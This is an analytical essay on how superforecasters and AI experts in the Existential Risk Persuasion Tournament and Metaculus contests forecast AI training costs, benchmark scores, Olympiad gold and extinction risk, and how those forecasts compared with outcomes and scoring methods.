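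Another reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, only about 16 of the 32 remained at the end. Participants received the near-term questions at random, so even fewer AI experts could have answered any one of them, and a few unusual people could then move the median. The same reader suspected that experts willing to debate human extinction with strangers for months are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That could raise their estimates of extinction risk, but its effect on a benchmark forecast is much less clear.

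In the summer of 2024 the Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and a second evaluation of FRI's report. It later used a language model to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the journal version. According to this comparison, some changes may have reflected the reviews, but the published article did not act on a request for more statistical metrics and inference.

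Readers also questioned the very small probabilities. When FRI surveyed the public separately, people who expressed extinction risks as odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. One reader asked whether the experts' 3% might also be an artefact of the response format. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. FRI had not tested this on experts or superforecasters. The problem matters much less for the near-term AI questions, many of which asked for a score or a sum of money.

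### Why so few people changed their minds

In the first stage, AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger is wary of attributing even this much convergence to persuasion, since news during the tournament could also have affected the experts.

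Participants put much of the blame on the format. One said good conversations had often changed his mind, but he doubted a thread of written comments ever had, and he had wanted to set up calls. Another thought that working first in separate groups had made people loyal to their own side. Karger followed the exchanges live and saw some of them stall, as when an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that this was only one man's opinion. He accepts that the format may not have suited the task, because nobody had to join a call and no moderator stepped in when two people were making no progress.

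The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix this in a follow-up with 22 people, for which it recruited one group that was very worried about AI and another that was very sceptical. They read background material, argued online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group had started at 25%. Karger concludes that poor engagement does not explain the disagreement. He says participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, but the concerned group's median was only 31 hours, against 80 for the sceptics, so the test was weaker for the concerned group than he suggests. The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. They expected the best of these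 to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

FRI went back to a few of the original participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still kept their forecasts. On Metaculus, by contrast, the crowd's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The journal article offers a psychological explanation for the stalemate, which it says would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. It notes that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. In the interview, Karger himself raises another possible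 explanation for the first pattern, which is that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. Two people who sincerely disagree about which one AI is following would give similar forecasts for 2024 and very different ones for 2100.

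## Forecasts of spending and computing power

In one XPT question, forecasters predicted how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. More computing power lets developers train a larger model on more data, which had been one of the most dependable ways to improve AI systems. Spending had been multiplying for years and, unlike a benchmark score, which can't go above 100%, had no fixed ceiling, so a forecaster who misjudged its growth could be wrong by a factor of five or ten.

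### The forecasts and the outcome

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the answers with figures from Epoch, a research institute that tracks the scale and cost of AI training. In May 2023, Epoch published a model that estimates when AI could transform the economy. The model needs a figure for current spending and a rate of growth.

| | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts | Epoch's 2023 inputs |
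|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | $35 million by end of 2024 | $60 million by end of 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in later spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |

Epoch estimates that the largest AI training run of 2023 cost more than the superforecasters expected any run to cost by the end of 2024, and as much as the experts expected.

The growth rates are harder to compare. The XPT did not ask for them, so Hadshar derived them from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, using each group's low forecasts for one end of the range and its high forecasts for the other. These derived rates are averages over 26 years, while Epoch's range comes from past spending. Growth at the top of Epoch's range could not last that long, because at 91% a year from $60 million, a single training run would cost more than the world's current annual output by about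 2045.

Comparing growth up to 2030 is fairer. The XPT median for 2030 was $100 million, according to a comment under Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023). Rising from $35 million to $100 million in six years requires growth of about 19% a year, still well below the bottom of Epoch's range.

These differences greatly affected longer-range forecasts. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs. With the XPT figures for spending and progress in algorithms, it moved to 2065 for superforecasters and 2052 for experts. Spending growth accounted for more of the change than any other input.

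Between 14 and 19 experts answered each of the questions Hadshar used, but only five to seven of them worked on AI. About a third came from other fields altogether, such as biological or nuclear risk. There were 31 or 32 superforecasters. The difference between $35 million and $60 million is therefore weak evidence about how much AI knowledge helps forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's public summary of the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025 gives no outcome for this one, so the comparison depends on other estimates. The most useful is from Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year*, which resolved one year's question at $178 million. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* included that result in December 2024, so it must refer to 2024 or earlier. The XPT asked for the largest run up to the end of 2024, so the correct answer is at least $178 million if the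 Metaculus figure is accurate. The superforecasters' median was about a fifth of that figure, and the experts' was about a third.

The Metaculus crowd gave a median forecast of $127.7 million and a 50% chance that the cost would fall between $60 million and $214 million. It did much better than either XPT group, but it had only 17 people, who could probably revise their forecasts long after the XPT had closed.

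### An out-of-date starting point

The superforecasters expected fairly fast growth up to 2024. Public figures at the time put the cost of the largest training runs at roughly $10 million, and one XPT team wrote that the cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years." At Epoch's growth rates, a cost of $10 million in October 2022 would rise to between $19 million and $41 million by the end of 2024, so the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million is near the top of that range. The forecast was too low mainly because the largest runs already cost more than $10 million when it was made.

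OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 without announcing it. Ben Cottier of Epoch later estimated the cost at $43 million, and Hadshar uses a figure of $50 million. If either figure is right, the largest run had already cost more than $35 million when the XPT closed. The question was about the largest run up to a future date, so the answer could not fall over time.

The question counted unreleased models, and although the participants could not have looked up GPT-4's cost, they had reason to suspect that such a run existed. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had guessed that the largest unreleased or proprietary run was two to eight times as expensive as the largest published one. Multiplying $10 million by that guess gives $20 million to $80 million, a range that includes the later estimates for GPT-4. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, found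 no sign in the superforecasters' written reasons that they had considered this possibility. She could not tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the possibility or misunderstood the rules.

An old starting figure is a weaker explanation for the low 2030 forecasts. Their median of $100 million was below the cost that Metaculus had accepted by 2024, and it implied only slow growth from $35 million.

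Cotra's own forecasts for the first years were too high. She thought it quite likely that a single training run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, cost about $4.6 million, although an unreleased run could have cost more. Cotra also forecast a $1 billion run by 2025, with a conservative estimate of $300 million. In 2022 she said that a market downturn had made the billion-dollar run less likely. Hadshar personally concluded in 2023 that Cotra had been a bit too aggressive and the XPT forecasters much too conservative. Hadshar worked with FRI, so she had no obvious reason to be hard on its participants.

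### Why the superforecasters expected low spending

FRI collected the arguments for low spending from the summaries that each XPT team wrote. One team pointed out that spending had already fallen below the trend of the 2010s. On that trend, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost less than $5 million. The team also calculated that if the trend continued, a training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' total budgets. This was a good argument against the fastest growth rates, but it could not rule out a slower rise to a few hundred million dollars, which was enough to make the forecast wrong.

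Other teams thought companies would become less willing to spend. Meta and Google were cutting costs in 2022, and one team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. Another wondered whether researchers had been showing off and would soon come to their senses. However, a company can reduce its total budget while moving money into AI. Other forecasters had expected spending to rise because rich companies were competing hard to develop and sell AI systems.

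Several teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to limit spending on training. These advances do lower the cost of reproducing a model of fixed ability each year, but developers may not spend less on their best model, because they can use the savings to train a bigger one. They had done this throughout the previous decade, when spending on training rose even though computing became cheaper.

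Another argument was based on DeepMind's Chinchilla results, which had shown in early 2022 that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Some XPT teams inferred that there would not be enough text to train models above roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so developers would build smaller models and use less compute. The prediction of less compute depends on text running out, because developers could otherwise train the smaller models on more text. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but needed about as much compute, because DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text. One forecaster who made the argument about data doubted that the limit would last, since developers could turn to sources such as video.

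Some reasons applied more to the distant future. Developers might assemble systems from separately trained parts, so total spending could rise while each experiment stayed small. One team thought training for more than a few months was unwise, which would limit the cost of a single run unless developers used more chips at once.

The most puzzling reason was that the most expensive experiments might never become public. Unpublished experiments still counted under the rules, and a panel of experts could settle the question if no authoritative source existed. Secrecy could make the answer hard to find, but the possibility of expensive secret experiments was a reason for a higher forecast.

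### Groupthink and hindsight

In a 2023 online discussion of the tournament report, one reader saw these forecasts as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters, who had seemed to the reader to defer to each other a lot. The revisions offer some support for this view. The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose only slightly. On this question, talking to superforecasters moved the experts away from the eventual answer.

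The superforecasters' forecasts were already low in the first stage, when everyone forecast alone, so discussion inside the tournament cannot explain those initial forecasts. Their written reasons also included several independent arguments and recorded objections to them. Discussion may have discouraged higher forecasts, but the evidence fits persuasion by plausible arguments just as well as it fits deference.

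Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had reviewed one of Hadshar's posts, criticized the forecasts more harshly in the comments under *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. He wrote that the more conservative forecasters seemed to live in a world where GPT-3 had proved that scaling doesn't work. He first misstated the most aggressive forecast as about $140 million for 2032, and corrected himself after FRI's Josh Rosenberg pointed out the error. The high-end forecast for 2030 was $250 million, which he still thought was far too low.

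He also pointed out that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing power. By his count, the most aggressive forecast for a single run in 2032 was only about a quarter of that half. But he used his mistaken figure, and with the correct one, $250 million for 2030, the share is about half. Microsoft's investment shows that large sums were available, but OpenAI could spread the computing power over several years and many experiments rather than use it all on one model.

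Another commenter replied that the forecasts were low but "not ridiculous," and that they dated from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, Microsoft's larger investment and any serious information about GPT-4. The October deadline for revisions also came before all three. Epoch's study of past training costs appeared only in 2023, so nobody in the tournament could have consulted it. In that study, Cottier found that the cost of final training runs had roughly tripled every year between 2009 and 2022 (0.49 orders of magnitude a year). Epoch's 34% to 91% was therefore a cautious interpretation of past growth.

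Before the deadline, participants could already have taken into account Microsoft's first investment, the rule on unreleased models and Cotra's guess about hidden runs. Applying Epoch's later growth range to her guess of $20 million to $80 million gives a cost of about $38 million to $330 million at the end of 2024. That range includes $178 million and starts just above the superforecasters' median. Nobody could have worked out the exact figure in October 2022, but a forecaster who took hidden runs seriously would have had good reason to forecast more than $35 million.

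### Professionals and the public on Metaculus

A second set of forecasts comes from Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, which covered 30 measures of global progress. Metaculus collected forecasts from a public tournament and from a smaller group of Pro Forecasters, generalists drawn from the most accurate 2% of its users. It published the results in February 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The training figures below are in operations.

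| Measure | Professional median | Public median | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, 2023 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest training run, 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2025 (operations per second) | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Investment in AI companies, 2025 | $340 billion | $489 billion | $345 billion or $582 billion |

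Both the professionals and the public underestimated training compute, the professionals by more. For 2025, the estimated outcome is about 17 times the professionals' median forecast and 8 times the public's. These multiples depend on an estimate for one model, xAI's Grok 4. It is more certain that both forecasts were too low, because Epoch AI estimates that a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and both medians were below that.

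Most of the professionals' error was already in their forecast for 2023, which was too low by a factor of about eight. They expected compute to grow a little more than fourfold from 2023 to 2025, but it grew about tenfold. As in the XPT's cost forecast, the forecasters misjudged how large the biggest training runs already were, or were about to become, more than they misjudged later growth.

The fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in 2025 was less than half as fast as either group had forecast. The professionals did well on slower-moving subjects. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 matched the later projection of 38.1 billion tonnes, while the public expected 36.2 billion. Their low forecasts for AI training therefore don't mean that they were poor forecasters or that they underestimated growth in all areas of computing.

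Which group forecast investment more accurately depends on how investment is defined. Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI at $345 billion for 2025, so by that measure the professionals' forecast would be almost exactly right and the public's too high. Total corporate investment, which includes mergers and acquisitions, was $582 billion. By that measure the professionals' forecast was about 40% too low and the public's was closer. Neither figure includes most of what large technology companies spend on their own data centres.

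In this comparison, a strong general forecasting record did not guarantee better forecasts of training compute. The comparison cannot show whether specialists would have done well, because anyone could enter the public tournament, just as anyone could answer Metaculus's benchmark questions.

### Too much progress in hardware

Prieto found a different pattern in the earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, where forecasters overestimated progress on the compute questions. Of the tournament's 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. When the tournament's forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to miss badly, with the outcome falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

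These compute questions covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and how much computing power a dollar buys on the best graphics chips. They did not measure the size of AI training runs, which can grow much larger in a year even if chips hardly improve, as long as companies buy more of them. Prieto's result therefore does not contradict the low forecasts of training cost. Most of his questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they cover little of the investment boom that followed.

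The XPT superforecasters were too pessimistic about chip prices. Their median forecast for 2024 implied 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times as many. Some participants used old data and unknowingly forecast prices higher than what chips already cost at the time. Part of the gap may come from the question's wording, because it was about the retail price of a widely used processor and large buyers pay less.

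The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Their forecasts implied that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard would halve every 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's two to three and a half years for AI in general. In December 2022, after the tournament closed, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reported that this requirement had been halving about every nine months for image classifiers. If that pace continued, the superforecasters' forecasts were too cautious.

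### Why training costs are hard to score

AI companies rarely publish what a training run cost, so outside researchers estimate how many chips the company used and for how long, then multiply by a price. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. The run costs about $43 million at $1 per chip-hour and about $130 million at $3. Cotra thought large companies paid one-third to one-half of the ordinary rental price, so two researchers who agree on the number of chips and the length of the run could still differ on its cost by a factor of two to three.

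The phrase "largest AI experiment" is ambiguous too. A developer usually runs many smaller tests before the final training run and pays staff throughout. Cotra estimated that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run. A $178 million run could therefore belong to a project costing $356 million to $1.8 billion. Forecasters who expected the same spending could give very different figures if they defined the phrase differently.

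Questions about training compute avoid the problem of prices, but someone still has to estimate the number of operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will pass 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. Its organisers will rely first on statements from developers, then on Epoch's estimates, and consult experts if neither is available. Forecasters therefore know whose number will count, but the rules don't make that number more accurate.

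The uncertainty affects how large the XPT groups' errors were more than which group was closer. The experts' median of $60 million is closer than the superforecasters' $35 million to any cost above $47.5 million, the midpoint between the two. Some estimates for GPT-4 alone are near $47.5 million, but the experts would still have been closer even if the $178 million that Metaculus accepted were three times the true cost.

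## Forecasts of benchmark scores and mathematical olympiad gold

Four other XPT questions about AI had clearer answers than the one on training costs. Three were about the best score on a benchmark in 2024, and the fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. For these four, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to the outcome.

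| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score in 2024 | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Best MMLU score in 2024 | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Best QuALITY score in 2024 | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

AI experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did, but still gave three of them no more than a 25% chance.

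### The tests and the results

The competition problems in Steinhardt's contest are from the MATH benchmark, and the exam questions are from MMLU. A Metaculus question that Matthew Barnett opened in December 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, so the record in 2024 was at least that high.

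*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a system can understand a long text. Its passages are about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, much longer than typical models of the time could process. People who had read the whole passage wrote the multiple-choice questions. For one long story, the question is why a character called Syme accepted a mission, and the correct option of four is that he expected a reward. Other people working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, which suggested that skimming was not enough. The best of the first models scored 55.4%, compared with 93.5% for humans.

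The test may have been easier for later models than this suggests. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests that reuses 202 of the questions, reports that a system can answer most QuALITY questions by extracting the right paragraphs. A model that can take in a whole 5,000-token passage might find those paragraphs more reliably than a person in a hurry. A forecaster who knew that models would soon accept longer texts had good reason to expect a large jump in scores.

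The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, whereas MATH checks only the final answer. Roughly the top 50 contestants score high enough for gold. Days before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet achieved the equivalent of gold. Google DeepMind reported a gold-level result on that year's problems, and FRI dates the achievement to July 2025.

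### Turning a forecast into a probability

If a forecaster expects a MATH score of about 80%, the chance they gave to 94.8% or higher has to be worked out from the rest of their forecast. Suppose someone's 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles are 70, 80 and 92, and the best score turns out to be 86. That is halfway between the last two quantiles, so a straight line between them puts the result at the 85th percentile, which means the forecaster gave a 15% chance to a score of 86 or higher. The same method works for the Olympiad, with years in place of scores.

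FRI's summary does not define the "achieved outcomes" its probabilities refer to. The natural interpretation is a score at least as high as the actual one, or gold at least as early, because the chance of any exact score would be tiny. If so, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50%, since results would fall above and below the forecaster's median equally often. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY would then mean that the result was only slightly above the middle of their forecast.

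The MATH figures are hard to reconcile with the group forecasts that Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in*. He put the AI experts' median for 2024 at 80% and their 95th percentile at 95%. That distribution implies a chance of just over 5% that the score would be 94.8% or more, but FRI reports 21.4%. The Metaculus crowd thought the score more likely to exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile than the experts', so the superforecasters' must have been lower. The superforecasters should therefore have put the chance of 94.8% or more below 5%, but FRI reports 9.3%.

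FRI may have used a lower MATH score than Metaculus did, perhaps because its question had a different closing date or stricter rules. A score of about 87% to 90% would fit the experts' 21.4%. FRI may also have averaged the probabilities of individual forecasters, which can give a very different answer from a distribution built from group medians. If two experts out of ten gave an outcome an 80% chance and the other eight gave it 5%, the average would be 20% and the median 5%.

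Averaging would help a group whose members disagreed, and there are signs that the AI experts did. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports how the spread of forecasts changed during the tournament on two longer-range questions. On the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' forecasts fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' forecasts rose by 35%. On whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the experts' roughly tripled. If the same happened on the benchmark questions, part of the experts' advantage came from a few members whose bold forecasts the rest of the group did not adopt.

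The experts' forecasts were closer to the actual MATH result under either explanation. The size of their advantage depends on a calculation that outsiders can't easily reproduce from the published summaries.

### Closer, and still too low

Converting FRI's probabilities into percentiles makes the two groups look further apart, assuming the probabilities are for scores at least that high and dates at least that early.

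| | Result's percentile in experts' forecast | In superforecasters' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79th | 91st |
| MMLU | 75th | 93rd |
| QuALITY | 57th | 80th |
| Olympiad gold | 91st | 98th |

The experts' 80% intervals, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, contained the three benchmark scores and narrowly missed the Olympiad result. The superforecasters' intervals contained only the QuALITY score. Even so, AI did better than the experts' median forecast on all four questions.

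The headline of Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) includes the verdict "They were all wrong." That is fair for the Olympiad, where the experts gave AI about a one in 12 chance of winning gold and the superforecasters about one in 43. It is too harsh on the experts' forecasts for the QuALITY benchmark.

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher outside the tournament, had arrived at almost the same number for the Olympiad. He published his forecast in February 2022 as part of a public disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how fast AI would improve. The Manifold prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes him giving about an 8% chance to gold by 2025 and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any one year's contest by then. He had significantly revised his guesses after looking up past problems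 and medal thresholds. He made the forecast before Minerva set its record on MATH, a result the XPT's experts had months to consider.

Minerva also changed the superforecasters' forecasts a great deal. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva reached that summer. AI experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt took this as a sign that the superforecasters had poor intuitions, but he allowed that they might have run out of time, or that the experts had heard about Minerva before the first forecasts were due. One participant later cited the miss on MATH in Steinhardt's contest as a warning "to not underestimate future progress!" FRI scored the final forecasts, so the 9.3% in its results already includes the superforecasters' correction after Minerva.

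Much of the remaining error was visible within a year. By August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2024 had nearly the same median as the experts', at 80.7%, but its 95th percentile was 97.5%, above the 94.8% that Metaculus later accepted. He attributed the difference to having practised calibration, since most novices make their intervals too narrow.

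The arguments that XPT teams recorded about advanced AI may partly explain why expectations were low. According to Hadshar, some forecasters doubted that larger models would keep improving at the same rate, or thought training data would run short. Others expected the last part of any task to be the hardest. When colleagues pointed to impressive recent progress, the doubters replied that those colleagues were giving too much weight to the last few years. But the teams wrote these arguments about a much more distant goal, and there is no evidence that the same people applied them to a reading test two years away.

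### Why the evidence is weaker than 65 to 1

The ratios in FRI's results can be combined into a single measure of how strongly the outcomes favour the experts. A likelihood ratio divides the probability that one set of forecasts gave to an event by the probability that the other set gave to it. For independent events the ratios multiply:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

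After these four questions, someone who started with no preference between the two sets of forecasts should consider the experts' set 65 times as credible. Someone who started out trusting the superforecasters four times as much, because of their record in world politics, should now favour the experts by about 16 to 1.

The four events were not independent, however. All depended heavily on language models getting better at reasoning, and a single model could raise several scores at once, as GPT-4 had in 2023. In *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, Metaculus warns that treating related questions as independent can overstate the statistical significance of a result. Its example is 15 questions about which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. A forecaster who misjudged the outbreak could get most of them wrong.

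An extreme case shows how large the overstatement can be. Suppose the experts gave a 25% chance to a surge in language models and the superforecasters gave it 10%. Both groups believed that all four results would happen if the surge came and that none would happen otherwise. Each question alone then gives a ratio of 2.5, and multiplying the four ratios gives 39. But the experts' probability of all four results together was 25% and the superforecasters' was 10%, so the correct ratio is still 2.5. The first result already shows that the surge took place, so the other three add no information.

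The real questions were less tightly linked than that. Models could have become good at reading long stories without learning to write proofs, and gold came after the benchmark questions had closed. The evidence is perhaps worth one or two independent questions of average strength, which would make the ratio roughly 3 to 8. An exact calculation would require joint forecasts of how likely each group thought the results were to occur together.

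Prior opinion matters more at this lower ratio. The person who trusted superforecasters four times as much would still slightly favour them at a ratio of 3, but would favour the experts by two to one at a ratio of 8. Someone with no initial preference should favour the experts in either case.

The number of experts was also small. Hadshar counts nine AI experts who answered the question about the date of advanced AI and five who answered the one about Bostrom, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If seven experts answered the Olympiad question and FRI averaged their probabilities, one forecast of 40% and six of 3.4% would produce the reported 8.6%, and the ratio would mostly reflect one person's forecast.

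### Disputes over what counts

Benchmark records depend on the rules as well as the models. In August 2023 a paper reported that GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets it write and run programs, had scored 84.3% on MATH. That was almost 15 points above the June record and higher than the experts' median forecast for 2024. A commenter under *AI forecasting two years in* asked why the result should not count. Another replied that the problems assume no calculator, and that someone had pointed this out in a comment on Barnett's Metaculus question early in 2022. If calculators are allowed, a simple script can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers until one works, which no longer tests problem-solving. The second commenter didn't object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the original exams allow them.

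The MATH record would have risen sooner with tools allowed, so this dispute can't explain why forecasters underestimated progress, but it does affect how far off they were. Two people who agreed about how capable models would be in 2024 could still give different forecasts if only one of them assumed that programs were allowed.

The QuALITY result is more doubtful. FRI found that models had scored significantly higher than its participants expected, but forecasters on a similar Metaculus question overestimated the score. That question, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), covered the harder QuALITY questions and closed at the start of 2025. The median forecast among 36 forecasters was 80.6, with a middle range of 71.4 to 89.3. The result was 69.7, below that range.

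The two findings are compatible. Metaculus used a hard subset and a scoring method that deducts points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, as is usual with four options, a score of 69.7 corresponds to about 77% correct answers. The Metaculus forecasters may also have been more optimistic than the XPT's. But the low score could mean that nobody had submitted the best models, since developers lose interest in old benchmarks, so official records can lag behind what models can do. QuALITY contributes the smallest of the four ratios, and leaving it out reduces the 65 to about 30.

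Another possible objection is that data contamination raised the scores. The questions in all three benchmarks were public by the end of 2021, so some of them may have been in the models' training data along with their answers. But the forecasts were about reported scores, and a forecaster who expected contamination should have predicted higher ones. Contamination matters more when the scores are used to measure general ability. It's also a poor explanation for the Olympiad result, which both groups gave the lowest probability, because the 2025 problems were new.

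People could still disagree about what counted as Olympiad gold. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems, taking minutes on some and up to three days on others. People had first translated the problems into a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the discussion on Manifold, traders argued about whether such a result would qualify if it reached gold, and one pointed out that Christiano had accepted formal proofs. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, also allowed formal proofs but held the AI to the same time limits as the students. Kalshi's real-money market, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, required confirmation from a committee that had set an Olympiad challenge for AI and from XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds a prize for an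 AI that wins gold.

Forecasters expected these definitions to be met at different times. Shortly before the 2025 contest, the Metaculus crowd expected a publicly available language model to reach gold in January 2026 and an open-source system to do so in June 2026. In Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), forecasters gave only a 17% chance that anyone would win the prize in 2025.

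A stricter definition could therefore have left the XPT question unresolved in the summer of 2025, making "not yet" the correct answer. The superforecasters had given that answer a probability of 97.7% and the experts 91.4%, a ratio of only 1.07 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. Combined with the three benchmark results, and still treating all four as independent, the ratio would have been about 16 to 1 in the experts' favour.

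## The overall result: equal accuracy across 38 questions

Despite the AI experts' lead on those four questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields across the 38 tournament questions with answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The infectious-disease study that Leech and Yagudin reviewed had a similar result.

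The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Some asked whether a rare event would happen, and others asked for a number, such as a price or a test score.

### One scale for dollars, tonnes and test scores

An error of three dollars can't be averaged with an error of ten percentage points. Researchers usually get round this by standardising, which means measuring each person's error against the errors other people made on the same question. Suppose participants missed a hydrogen price by $3.50 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around that average) of $1. On a mathematics benchmark they missed by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone who missed by $3 and by 16 points did half a standard deviation better than average on both:

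(3.50 − 3.00) / 1 = 0.5 and (20 − 16) / 8 = 0.5

Standardised scores compare participants with each other. If everyone in the example had missed the benchmark by another 20 points, their scores would be the same. Two groups can therefore have equal scores even when both were badly wrong, as they were about the Olympiad.

If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.18 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The Forecasting Research Institute compares this to the difference between a median performance and a slightly above-average one. Its sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. That gap is ten times the gap between the participant groups, so the questions could reveal a large difference in accuracy. Part of the public's gap probably reflects effort, since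 the tournament's participants had months to read each other's arguments and could earn money for being right.

### Why simple rules beat most people

Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat either the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. FRI says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or slow-moving quantities that continued on their existing trends.

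On rare events, the no-change rule has an advantage that says little about anyone's judgement. Take ten independent events, each with a true chance of 2%. A perfect forecaster gives 2% to each of them, while the no-change rule gives zero. The chance that none of the ten happens is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

In that case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the perfect forecaster gets 0.0004. The perfect forecaster loses this way about four times out of five. If one of the events does happen, the forecaster's average score is 0.0964 and the rule's is only slightly worse, at 0.1. The logarithmic score would give the rule an infinite penalty for the same mistake. Losing to the no-change rule over two or three quiet years is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster's estimates of the chance of a bioweapon attack.

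It is also hard to tell two groups apart in years when few of the forecast events happen. If superforecasters give a rare event 1% and experts give it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by 0.0008. On Olympiad gold by July 2025, which did happen, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%, so their scores differ by 0.119, about 150 times as much. Standardising reduces this imbalance by measuring each difference against the spread of scores on that question. But then a narrow lead on an event that nobody expected and that didn't happen can count as much as a clear lead on a question where AI surprised almost everyone.

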